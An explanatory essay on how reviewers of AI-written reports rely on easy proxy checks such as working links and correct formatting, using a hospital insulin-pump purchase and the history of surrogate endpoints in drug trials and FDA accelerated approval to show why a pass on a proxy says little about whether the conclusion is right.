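# When Human Overseers Check an Easy Proxy Instead of the Claim That Matters

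## Proxy checks and surrogate endpoints

Part of overseeing an AI system is deciding whether to rely on what it produces. Overseers often cannot examine the conclusion they are about to act on, so they examine something easier to check, such as whether the cited pages exist, whether a program passes its tests, or whether a document has the required sections. Medicine has an older version of this practice. Trials of new drugs often measure cholesterol, blood pressure or tumour size instead of heart attacks, strokes and deaths, and statisticians and drug regulators have worked for decades to determine when that is safe.

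Suppose a hospital is choosing between two insulin pumps, small wearable devices that deliver insulin to people with diabetes throughout the day. It asks an AI system to compare them, and the system returns a report with forty cited sources, a cost table and a recommendation to buy pump A. A purchasing officer finds that the links open, the cost table adds up and the layout matches the hospital's template, so she approves the report. She does not check whether the recommendation follows from the evidence, and in this case it does not. The main trial cited for pump A compared it with injections, and no source in the report compares A with B on how often patients' blood sugar falls dangerously low, which is what the hospital most needs to know.

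The target claim is the conclusion on which a decision rests, here that pump A is the better buy for this hospital's patients. A proxy check tests an attribute of the output that is easier to check, instead of verifying the target claim. The officer ran three proxy checks. If pump B is the better buy, her sign-off was a false pass, meaning that the output passed the proxy checks although the target claim was wrong. If pump A is better, the report's conclusion and her sign-off were both right by luck. The pattern is common. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 94% of the links in reports by leading models worked, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the facts attached to them.

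A test is a proxy only relative to some claim. Opening a link settles whether the page exists, so it is not a proxy for that claim. Reading the page to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it is a much better check on the pump report, but it is still a proxy. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that a text can support a claim and still be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

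Gold-standard review is the expensive examination that settles, as well as anyone can, whether the target claim is right. For the pumps, a diabetes specialist and a trial statistician might read the cited studies, search for the ones the report left out, and reach their own recommendation before looking at the system's. Experts can still miss errors. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to judge claims in AI-written reports on their own fields, including hidden test claims whose answers the researchers already knew. Working unassisted, the specialists got 60.8% of the test claims right. The researchers had planted errors in four in five of those claims, so the figure mostly reflects missed errors. Accuracy on the test claims rose over four rounds to 90.9% when the specialists instead ruled on disputes, comparing the standing verdict on a claim with a rival verdict and evidence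 from an AI agent. An expert's first reading is therefore a weak gold standard, at least for long technical reports.

Drug trials use parallel terms. A clinical endpoint directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint is a marker that a trial measures instead. It does not measure the patient's benefit directly, but scientists expect it to predict that benefit and need evidence that it does. Both definitions follow the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health.

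The glossary also defines analytical validation, which establishes that a test performs well technically, for example that it is accurate and precise. It does not establish that the result is useful, though reviewers of AI output easily confuse the two. A link checker that never mistakes a dead link for a live one has perfect analytical validity but may still be useless for choosing a pump.

### Why people use stand-ins

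The plainest reason is that checking the claims themselves takes too long. Huang and colleagues note that verifying a single claim in a research report can take hours and that one report may contain hundreds of claims. At two hours a claim, a report with 300 claims would occupy one specialist for 600 hours, or about fifteen working weeks. No hospital will spend that long on a purchasing memo, and one that did would have little reason to ask an AI system for it. Checking also takes expertise, and a hospital cannot always hire a specialist in time. The purchasing officer can add up prices but cannot judge a trial of insulin delivery, and Huang and colleagues observe that verification becomes much harder even for specialists when a claim falls slightly outside their own field.

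Delay is another reason to check a proxy. The best evidence on whether the hospital chose well would be its patients' emergency admissions over the next few years, which arrive too late to inform the choice. Drug developers face the same problem. According to the FDA's *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints*, trials use surrogates where the clinical outcome might take a very long time to study, and a good surrogate allows smaller and shorter trials. The agency approved 45% of new drugs on the basis of a surrogate between 2010 and 2012. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* adds that in some cases a trial that waited for the clinical endpoint would be unethical.

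Using a surrogate endpoint can save less time than expected. Many cancer trials measure progression-free survival, the time until the disease worsens or the patient dies, instead of overall survival. *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* cites a retrospective analysis that found this saved a median of about 11 months. Whether that justifies the extra uncertainty depends on the disease and on how well progression-free survival predicts overall survival. The officer faces the same trade-off, and might save two days by not telephoning a diabetes specialist about a contract that will run for years.

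Stand-ins can still be reasonable, and blood pressure is the standard good example. Ellenberg (1993) observed in *Surrogate endpoints* that lowering a patient's raised blood pressure does not immediately improve physical functioning or quality of life. Researchers accept it as a surrogate because many trials of different drugs have shown that lowering it reduces the risk of stroke. Regulators can therefore approve a new drug for high blood pressure based on its effect on the marker. This shortcut is justified because people have measured both the marker and the outcome and compared them. The officer's three checks have no such record. Nobody at the hospital has ever checked whether the reports with working links were the ones that turned out to be right.

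The FDA warns that therapies that improved a validated surrogate in one setting have proved ineffective or harmful in another, usually because they had other effects that the surrogate did not capture.

### From drug trials to AI oversight

Several papers have applied the vocabulary of drug trials to AI. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) draws on surrogate outcomes to argue that even a well-designed benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) leaves gaps between a medical language model's score and its performance in use. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) develops the comparison most fully, for companies deciding whether to release a change to a product built on a language model. The mapping below follows the same logic.

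| In a drug trial | In AI oversight | In the pump example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient | Single output | One purchasing report |
| Treatment | Change to the AI system | A new model, or new instructions to the old one |
| Marker | Result of the proxy check | Links open, sums add up, format is right |
| Survival | Correct conclusion | The recommended pump is the better buy |

People tend to overlook the second row. A reviewer with one report in hand wants to know whether reports that pass are usually right. A hospital deciding whether to switch to a new version of the system needs to know whether a version that passes more often is also right more often. Schultzberg proves that a yes to one question does not imply a yes to the other. The formal result concerns statistical criteria for surrogates, but a simple example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the supplier adds a step that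 tests every link and replaces the dead ones. More reports pass, but the reasoning about pumps is unchanged, so the share of correct recommendations stays the same. Similarly, some real drugs have improved a marker without helping the patient.

The analogy with medicine is imperfect, and some of the differences make AI reports harder to evaluate than treatments. High blood pressure contributes to stroke, so lowering it has some prospect of helping, but a working link does not make a recommendation right. At most it suggests that the supplier was careful elsewhere, and a supplier can provide working links without taking that care. Survival is also about as unambiguous as an outcome can be, whereas two competent specialists may disagree about pumps. On the other hand, a stored report does not change, so a hospital can subject last year's reports to gold-standard review at any time, which is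 much easier than running a mortality trial.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose the system writes 1,000 reports of this kind, and gold-standard review would find 800 of them right and 200 wrong. Suppose also that the proxy check passes 98% of the right reports and 90% of the wrong ones. (The figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible for a check on links and formatting, since a report can be wrong about pumps and have impeccable links.)

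| | Right | Wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | 784 | 180 | 964 |
| Fail | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the 964 reports that pass, 784 (81.3%) are right. Before the check, the officer could have expected an 80% chance that any given report was right. The check has raised that chance by only 1.3 percentage points, and she has signed 180 of the 200 wrong reports.

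Doctors do this calculation with odds, and Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, lay out the steps for eye clinics. Adapted to reports, the rule is:

odds of being right after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of right reports ÷ pass rate of wrong reports)

The odds before the check are 800 to 200, or 4. The fraction in brackets, the likelihood ratio, is 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 4.36, or a probability of 81.3%. In Parikh and colleagues' guide to interpreting likelihood ratios, a value of 1 means no change in likelihood, and a value between 1 and 2 means a minimal increase.

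A check is informative only if right and wrong reports pass it at different rates. If it passes 98% of both, 80% of the passing reports are right, just as before, however carefully the officer carries it out. If it passed 98% of right reports and only 20% of wrong ones, 824 of 1,000 reports would pass, and 95.1% of those would be right. How much a pass raises the odds that a report is right depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, not on the gap in percentage points. A strict check that passed 10% of right reports and 2% of wrong ones would have the same eight-point gap as the officer's check, yet 95.2% of the passing reports would be right. However, it would also reject 720 right reports.

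The headline pass rate, here 96.4%, shows none of this because it combines the two rates that matter. It is also the figure a supplier is most likely to advertise and a manager is most likely to see on a dashboard. Separating the two rates requires gold-standard review of a sample of reports.

Running several similar checks helps less than it seems to. Parikh and colleagues multiply the ratios of successive tests. By that method, if the officer ran three separate checks, each with a ratio of 1.09, three passes would raise the probability from 80% to 83.8%. The multiplication assumes that, among wrong reports, passing one check makes passing the next no more likely. Checks of links, sums and format probably violate this assumption, which would make the real gain even smaller, since a system polished enough to get one of them right will tend to get the others right too.

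Of the 36 reports that fail, 20 (56%) are wrong, compared with 20% of all reports. The officer therefore learns a fair amount when a report fails, but failures are rare, and a pass provides almost no information.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Political scientists have a name for a test with this asymmetry. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011), a guide to weighing evidence about single cases, describes a "hoop test" as one that eliminates a hypothesis if it fails but does not confirm it if it passes. Passing a "smoking-gun" test does confirm the hypothesis, though failing does not eliminate it. Most proxy checks on AI work are hoop tests, and reviewers make a mistake when they treat a pass as confirmation.

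The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, applies a hoop test to submissions. CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the server's computer science section, said in a statement published by 404 Media that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper." arXiv treats one visible lapse as evidence of carelessness in the rest of the paper, but it does not treat a clean reference list as grounds for believing it.

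A genuine source is necessary for relying on the report, but the report's conclusion can be true without one. A report that cites an invented trial might still recommend the better pump, which is why 16 right reports fail in the calculation above. The officer should still reject such a report, because she no longer has grounds for believing its recommendation and can commission another report. Collier's 2019 addendum endorses later work that replaces the yes-or-no categories with matters of degree, and the two pass rates are one way to express that degree.

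People can fix a proxy without checking the claim it stands for, as a 2025 consulting case shows. Deloitte's Australian firm had to refund part of its fee for a $290,000 report on welfare after a researcher noticed what Fortune (2025) described as references to nonexistent academic papers and a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. The firm issued a new version that removed the fabricated material and disclosed the use of an AI system, according to an earlier Fortune (2025) article. Deloitte wrote that the updates "in no way impact or affect" the findings and recommendations. That may be true, but if so, the findings never depended on those references, and correcting them did not test the findings. The new version, with the same recommendations, would pass a reference check that the first one failed.

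Real sources are also becoming a weaker sign of quality as tools improve. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, ran 100 references from two AI academic search tools through an automated verifier and found that none was fabricated. Such tools retrieve real papers first, then use ordinary code to confirm that each citation matches one of them. Tay concludes that a verified citation proves that a paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. These tools push the pass rates for both right and wrong reports towards 100%, and the closer both rates get to 100%, the less the check distinguishes between them. The officer would do better to ask whether any of the forty sources compares pump A with pump B. That takes longer than clicking links, but a wrong report is much more likely to fail that check.

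## Drugs that improved the marker and did not help the patient

A drug can reliably improve a marker whose better readings often go with longer survival, yet fail to lengthen survival or even shorten it. The biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets gave four explanations, each with a diagram, in a 1996 paper, *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials: Are We Being Misled?* DeMets reproduces the diagrams in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*. The marker may not be on the path by which the disease harms the patient. The disease may cause harm along several paths, while the drug blocks only the one that runs through the marker. The drug may work along a path that bypasses the marker, so its benefit does not show up in the reading. Or the drug may harm the patient through effects unrelated to the disease. A failed trial shows that the marker was misleading, but it often doesn't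 show which explanation is right.

### A marker off the causal path

CD4 cells are white blood cells that HIV destroys, and doctors count them to follow the infection. Among pregnant women with HIV, those with low counts are more likely to pass the virus to their babies. Fleming (2005), in *Surrogate Endpoints And FDA's Accelerated Approval Process*, explains that a large amount of virus in the mother's blood both lowers her CD4 count and makes transmission more likely. The drug interleukin-2 raises the count but would leave the virus in place, so Fleming would not expect a dose before delivery to protect the baby.

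Prostate-specific antigen has the same weakness. A growing prostate tumour raises the level of this protein in the blood, so it is useful for detecting cancer and judging a patient's prospects. Correlation is enough for those uses, but "a correlate does not a surrogate make," as Fleming put it, and a drug trial needs more because a treatment could lower the protein without doing much to the tumour.

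These two examples rest on reasoning about biology. A large trial published in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a marker lies on the causal path to a disease. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a cholesterol-carrying particle. Its level in the blood is mostly inherited, and people with high levels have more heart disease. The Lp(a)HORIZON trial compared the drug pelacarsen with placebo in more than 8,300 people with cardiovascular disease and high Lp(a) who were already receiving standard treatment. The investigators counted cardiovascular deaths, non-fatal heart attacks and strokes, and urgent procedures to restore blood flow to the heart. Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events*, reports that after a year Lp(a) had fallen by 78.4% on pelacarsen and 3.2% on placebo. The hazard ratio, which is the rate of events on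 the drug divided by the rate on placebo, was 1.02, so the drug made no detectable difference to these events.

The failure may mean that Lp(a) does not cause these events, or that it does but a drug has to lower it further. European Biotechnology's *Novartis' Lp(a) drug misses Phase 3 endpoint* calls the question unresolved, and Novartis (2026), the company developing pelacarsen, still described high Lp(a) as a causal risk factor in its statement announcing the failure. The question matters for the next drug, but in either case a 78% fall would have looked like a success to anyone who had to judge pelacarsen on the marker alone.

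Even when a marker clearly lies on the causal path to the outcome, researchers may not know how large, how early or how lasting a change in it has to be. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, describe a comparison of reteplase and alteplase, two drugs that dissolve the clot in a heart attack. In an early trial, reteplase had restored good blood flow in 51% of patients after an hour, against 37% for alteplase, and it still led at 90 minutes. A trial of 15,000 patients then found almost identical death rates at 30 days, 7.43% for reteplase and 7.22% for alteplase. Researchers went back to the early trial and saw that alteplase had led at 30 minutes, by 39% to 27%. Blood flow in those early minutes may have mattered most, although researchers proposed that explanation only after the disappointing result.

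The length of the reference list could be this kind of marker for the hospital's pump report. A thorough search tends to produce both a long list and a sound recommendation, but telling the system to cite at least forty sources lengthens the list without making the search more thorough.

### One path among several

Many people carry the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in their noses, and carriers have a higher risk of a wound infection after surgery. Fleming recounts a trial of an antibiotic nasal ointment by Trish Perl and colleagues, with about 4,000 surgical patients. After the operation, 4.6% of treated patients carried the bacterium in their noses, compared with 21.3% of those on placebo. Infections at the surgical site were about as common in both groups, at 2.3% and 2.4%. The ointment treated the nose, but bacteria can also reach a wound from the skin or the gut, and they may return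 to the nose once treatment ends.

Fluoride for osteoporosis was a more serious disappointment. Women lose bone after menopause, and those who lose more of it break bones more often. Fluoride stimulates the growth of new bone, so doctors hoped that it would prevent fractures. In a 1990 trial, Riggs and colleagues randomly assigned 202 postmenopausal women to fluoride or placebo and gave all of them calcium. DeMets's slides give the results:

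| | Fluoride | Placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect on bone density, spine | +35% | |
| Effect on bone density, top of the thigh bone | +12% | |
| Fractures of the vertebrae | 163 | 136 |
| Other fractures | 72 | 24 |

A bone's strength depends on its structure as well as its density, so a drug that adds bone of poor quality can raise density without making the skeleton stronger. In this trial, though, the women on fluoride had three times as many fractures outside the spine, so the drug itself probably did harm by weakening some bones.

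The pump recommendation likewise depends on several things, including prices and clinical evidence. If the supplier perfects the cost table but the clinical comparison is still missing, the hospital may have exact prices and still choose the wrong pump.

### A benefit that the marker misses

Markers can also make a good drug look useless. In chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder, white blood cells engulf bacteria but cannot kill them properly, so patients suffer repeated serious infections. Researchers planned a trial of interferon gamma, a protein that stimulates the immune system. Fleming and Powers report that the designers seriously considered two laboratory markers as primary endpoints, because the patients were children and the markers would have allowed a smaller and shorter trial. The markers were how well a patient's cells killed bacteria and how much superoxide, a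 substance used in the killing, the cells made.

In the published results, the drug reduced the rate of recurrent serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on either marker. It evidently helped in some other way. If the researchers had relied on the markers, they would have abandoned a treatment that prevented most of these infections.

A marker that misses part of a benefit can also rank two treatments in the wrong order. A Swedish trial tested two whooping cough vaccines, one from Aventis Pasteur and one from SmithKline Beecham, each against a control group that received no whooping cough component. The SmithKline Beecham vaccine produced the better response on the two leading antibody markers, but it reduced cases by only 58%, while the Aventis Pasteur vaccine reduced them by 85%. Fleming and Powers think the most likely reason is that the Aventis Pasteur vaccine also provoked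 responses to other parts of the bacterium, which the two markers did not measure. They add that the antibodies may also have differed in how long they lasted.

A marker measured early can also make a helpful treatment look harmful. DeMets describes a trial in which investigators tested tight glucose control in 1,441 people with diabetes and followed them for an average of six years. Early on, microaneurysms, small bulges in the blood vessels of the retina, trended in the wrong direction with this treatment. Over the longer term, tight control clearly reduced visual impairment and the need for laser surgery.

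If the hospital's supplier taught the system to look for trials that compare pump A directly with pump B, the recommendations would improve. But the links, sums and formatting would pass the officer's checks about as often as before, so an officer who compared the two versions on those checks would see no reason to switch.

### Harm along another path

The best-known failure involves encainide and flecainide. Both drugs suppress ventricular premature beats, which are extra, out-of-rhythm heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed the drugs to heart attack survivors, hoping to prevent sudden death.

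Doctors had good reasons to suppress premature beats after a heart attack. Follow-up studies had shown that survivors with frequent premature beats were more likely to die. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, notes that this held regardless of how well the heart pumped, so the beats did not seem to be merely a sign of a badly damaged heart. According to Wiki Journal Club, short runs of rapid ventricular beats more than a week after a heart attack were associated with twice the risk of sudden death. Sudden death in these patients usually results from an arrhythmia, so it was natural to think that small disturbances set off the fatal one. NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), by the cardiologist Mike Lauer, explains that doctors inferred the drugs should reduce sudden death because premature beats mean a higher risk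 of it and the drugs remove those beats.

Nobody had a trial large enough to show that suppressing the beats saved lives. *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* (1985) reported that 98% of the 65 university cardiologists who answered its survey had seen antiarrhythmic drugs make a patient's arrhythmia worse. They could not judge from individual cases whether such harm outweighed the expected benefit. Lauer recalls that many doctors thought the drugs so obviously worked that a placebo-controlled trial would be unethical. The manufacturers estimated that by the spring of 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs.

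The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) went ahead anyway, with US government sponsorship. Its investigators recruited 2,309 people who had had a heart attack, had at least six premature beats an hour, and had few or no symptoms from them. They first tried each patient on encainide, flecainide or moricizine and used a portable heart monitor to see whether the premature beats subsided. They then randomly assigned only the 1,727 patients (75%) whose beats had subsided to the drug or placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already passed the proxy check.

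The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) shows that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. They had expected the drugs to help, and their statistical plan reflected this. DeMets's slides show a formal boundary for stopping early because of benefit, but only an advisory one for harm. A fuller analysis, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991), sorted the deaths by cause.

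| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart-related cause | 17 | 5 |
| Cause unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The drugs suppressed minor arrhythmias but increased deaths from fatal ones. Maloney writes that a drug that suppresses minor arrhythmias may also turn harmless premature beats into a lethal fast rhythm, or make a fatal rhythm easier to trigger when the heart is short of blood. According to the 1991 analysis, however, the mechanism was unknown. Some of the excess deaths were from shock after a new heart attack (11 on the drugs, 3 on placebo), which suggests that the drugs did not kill only by disturbing the heart's rhythm. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were no more common on the drugs than on placebo, so doctors watching for milder side effects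 would have had no warning. The investigators later tested moricizine separately, and *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that they stopped early again, partly because of excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

Torcetrapib failed in a similar way, although it improved two markers. The drug raises HDL cholesterol, which is associated with a lower risk of heart disease, by blocking a protein called CETP. The ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 people at high cardiovascular risk. All took atorvastatin, a statin that lowers LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25% in the torcetrapib group. Yet that group's rate of cardiovascular events was 25% higher than on atorvastatin alone, and its death rate was 58% higher. The trial ended after a median of 550 days instead of the planned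 four and a half years, according to NEJM Clinician.

Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by an average of 5.4 mm Hg and increased levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Fleming and Powers suggest that the rise in blood pressure may explain the deaths. But the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients with a larger rise in blood pressure had lower mortality than patients with a smaller one. That comparison is weak evidence because the two groups may have differed in other ways. Aldosterone and the blocking of CETP itself are also possible causes, and none has been conclusively established.

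Fleming and Powers argue that the mistake was to apply evidence from one class of drugs to another. Statins had improved cholesterol and prevented heart attacks, so a new drug that improved cholesterol seemed promising. But the statin trials could not reveal side effects that only the new class had.

HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the preceding months, can be a useful marker for one outcome and a misleading one for another. Fleming and Powers classify it as a validated surrogate for damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eye, in type 2 diabetes. In the ACCORD trial, however, a strategy that lowered HbA1c by an additional percentage point increased mortality, possibly because it caused dangerously low blood sugar. The diabetes drug rosiglitazone also lowered HbA1c, but later trials gave evidence that it increased the risk of cardiovascular disease and death.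 A hospital that compared insulin pumps on HbA1c alone could make the same mistake, because a lower average can hide more episodes of low blood sugar.

The Normal Hematocrit Trial enrolled 1,233 people with end-stage kidney disease, who are usually anaemic. It compared a standard dose of epoetin, a drug that stimulates red-cell production, with a high dose. In both arms, patients who reached a higher haematocrit, the share of the blood that consists of red cells, died less often. Fleming and Powers pooled the arms and put the difference at about 30% lower mortality for every ten points of haematocrit. The high dose raised haematocrit, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by about 30%, or 38 additional patients. Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox. Healthier patients may have reached higher levels more easily, while the high dose increased the risk of blood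 clots. Checking only that haematocrit predicted survival among treated patients would have made the high dose look good.

Telling the hospital's system to attach a working link to every statement could do similar damage. The system might leave out a safety warning that is available only in print, which would raise the pass rate but make the recommendation worse.

### Markers that held up

Blood pressure has a much better record as a marker because of how researchers tested it. In June 2005 an FDA advisory committee considered an analysis that plotted each trial's effect on major cardiovascular events against how much more the drug lowered systolic pressure than the comparison treatment did. Larger falls in pressure went with larger reductions in events, closely enough that the effect on pressure predicted the effect on events.

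The analysts examined low-dose diuretics, beta-blockers, ACE inhibitors, calcium channel blockers and angiotensin receptor blockers separately, in case any class had a harmful side effect that blood pressure would not reveal. This took trials with about 500,000 patients in total. The trials were all randomised, because records of ordinary care cannot separate a drug's effect from differences between the patients who receive it.

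The analysts also distinguished between outcomes. According to Fleming and Powers, a drug's effect on blood pressure predicted its effect on stroke very well, on heart attacks and deaths less well, and on heart failure poorly. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* quotes a trial that relied on a meta-analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants. The two analyses agree about stroke, but in the larger one heart failure also fell in proportion to the reduction in blood pressure. Whether blood pressure predicts a drug's effect on heart failure therefore depends on which trials an analysis includes.

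Even this evidence does not cover every drug that lowers blood pressure. *The Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Regulating Medicines for Cardio-Renal Disease* cites the ALTITUDE trial, in which aliskiren, a drug outside those five classes, lowered blood pressure but increased the risk of stroke, the outcome that blood pressure usually predicts best.

HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, lies on the main causal path because the virus drives the disease, whereas the CD4 count lies further downstream. Ciani, Manyara and Taylor (2022), in *Need for better reporting of trials with surrogate endpoints*, list viral load among the markers that US and European regulators have accepted when licensing drugs. Fleming and Powers are more cautious. They rank large and lasting reductions in viral load, in some treatment settings, as "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, one level below blood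 pressure. Fleming's example of a convincing effect is a viral load that stays undetectable for six months in patients with advanced infection.

Preventing a mother from passing HIV to her baby can also serve as a surrogate for the child's survival, depending on the intervention. Fleming accepts it for short courses of antiviral drugs but warns against extending it to formula feeding. Formula prevents transmission through breast milk, but a baby fed formula made with contaminated water may die of a bacterial infection.

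Regulators now accept LDL cholesterol as a marker for a drug even when the evidence that lowering it helps patients comes from other drugs. Novartis (2026) announced in August that the FDA had updated the label of inclisiran, an LDL-lowering drug, to recognise that lowering LDL reduces cardiovascular events. The supporting evidence came from statins and from antibodies against a protein called PCSK9. Inclisiran reduces production of the same protein, so inferring its benefit from those antibodies is much more reasonable than inferring torcetrapib's benefit from statins. The inference could still be wrong, because torcetrapib also lowered LDL without helping patients.

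### How often outcome trials confirm a marker result

Lists of failures cannot show how often markers mislead, because people collect the striking cases. *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, by DeMets, gives such a list, including trials in which supplements raised beta carotene in the blood but lung cancer deaths also rose. To estimate the failure rate, researchers need to systematically count trials that used a marker as the main endpoint, then search for later trials of the same treatments.

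Trials with a surrogate as the main endpoint are common. In *Trends in utilization of surrogate endpoints*, Georgiopoulou, Fonarow and colleagues classified 1,224 cardiovascular trials published in eight leading journals between 2001 and 2012. The main endpoint was clinical in 55.3% of them, intermediate in 13.5%, and a surrogate in the remaining 31% or so.

Three leading medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, published 220 cardiovascular trials with a surrogate as the primary endpoint between 1990 and 2011. In 157 of them (71%) the treatment improved the marker as hoped. Only 59 of the 220 led to a later trial that measured clinical outcomes. Among those 59, a positive marker result preceded a positive outcome trial 24 times and a negative outcome trial 20 times. In three cases the marker trial was negative and the treatment later turned out to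 help. If the remaining 12 treatments failed on both counts, the results look like this:

| | Outcome trial showed benefit | Outcome trial showed no benefit | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marker improved | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| Marker did not improve | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 27 | 32 | 59 |

Of the 27 treatments that helped patients, 89% had improved the marker, but so had 63% of the 32 that did not help. The likelihood ratio, which was also used for the pump reports, is about 1.4 here, which counts as a minimal increase in Parikh and colleagues' guide. A good marker result raised the chance of benefit to patients from 46% to 55%, and a bad one lowered it to 20%. Marker trials in cardiology have therefore been better for ruling treatments out than for showing that they help, although a negative result can be wrong, as it was for interferon gamma.

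These percentages describe only the treatments that researchers chose to test further, which may have been the most promising ones or the most doubtful. No later outcome trial was found for 113 of the 157 treatments that improved their marker.

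## How drug regulators let a marker stand in for a benefit

Regulators know this record and still approve drugs on markers, because a trial that measures deaths can take longer than seriously ill patients can wait. The FDA tries to limit the harm by requiring more from a company when the evidence for its marker is weaker.

### Three grades of marker

The FDA grades surrogate endpoints as candidate, reasonably likely or validated. Researchers are still evaluating candidates, which cannot support approval. Under the FDA definition quoted in AgencyIQ's *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?*, a reasonably likely surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological argument behind it but too little clinical data to count as validated. A drug can get traditional approval for improving a validated surrogate, but only accelerated approval for improving a reasonably likely one. Accelerated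 approval obliges the company to test for the benefit afterwards.

The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance for companies, acknowledges that the line between the grades is a matter of judgement. The best support for a marker comes from trials in which treatments helped patients and larger changes in the marker went with larger benefits. Such trials are scarce in rare diseases, so for these the agency also weighs animal studies, epidemiology and knowledge of how the disease works. Some markers fail outright. For example, when a fever-reducing drug lowers the temperature of a patient with an infection, the drop does not predict any effect on the infection.

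Regulators can also move a marker into a higher category. The FDA used to grant HIV drugs accelerated approval for suppressing the virus for 24 weeks, and accepted 48 weeks of suppression as confirmation. It now treats viral load as a validated marker, so 24 weeks of suppression can support traditional approval. By these standards, the purchasing officer's link check is at most a candidate marker.

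The size of the effect on a marker matters as well as the choice of marker. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that muscles need, and the drug eteplirsen is meant to make their bodies produce a shortened version. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that people with a milder form of the disease typically have 10% to 50% of the normal level, and that key FDA staff wanted to see at least 10%. Patients in the trials reached less than 1%. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2016 anyway, and the company has still not produced the confirmatory evidence.

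### Approval first, confirmation later

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS crisis, and Congress wrote it into law in 1997. It is for drugs that treat serious or life-threatening conditions that existing treatments do not handle well. These drugs must meet the same legal standard of effectiveness as any other, "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies, but the evidence can show an effect on the marker instead of a benefit to patients. One or more confirmatory trials test whether patients benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if these fail.

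For thirty years, a company could start the confirmatory trial after its drug was on sale. This was the weak point, because by then the company had the revenue and patients had less reason to join a trial that might assign them to the comparison treatment. IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026) cites a finding that trials begun after approval took a median of 18.5 months to start. In 2022, government inspectors found 104 approvals with incomplete trials, 35 of them past their original completion date. A few were five to nearly twelve years late.

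Congress responded in December 2022. The FDA may now refuse accelerated approval until the confirmatory trial is under way, and by the date of approval it must set conditions for the trial, such as enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies report progress about every 180 days, where they used to report once a year. The law also gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug when:

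- the company does not pursue the trial diligently;
- the trial fails to verify the benefit;
- other evidence shows that the drug has not been proved safe or effective;
- the company promotes the drug with false or misleading material.

The company can still appeal in writing, meet the commissioner or a delegate, and in some cases ask for a hearing before outside advisers. The public can also comment.

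The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) proposes a definition of "under way". The trial must have a realistic completion date, the company's progress and plans must make timely completion likely, and the first patients must have enrolled. The agency may relax the requirement for some rare diseases, or where a trial has to wait for an event such as an outbreak. This guidance is also a draft, and neither document binds the FDA or companies. In February 2026 the agency released another draft on individualised therapies, for which large trials are rarely possible (listed in Akin Gump's *FDA Announces Draft Guidance for Industry Regarding Accelerated Approval*).

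Under the same procedure, the hospital's officer could buy pump A based on her three checks only if a specialist had already begun comparing the two pumps. She would also need a due date for the result and a contract that let her return the pumps.

However, in September 2026 Hilzenrath reported in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that many of the studies the FDA allows companies to finish after approval, for both drugs and devices, were behind schedule or overdue.

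### Bevacizumab and lurbinectedin

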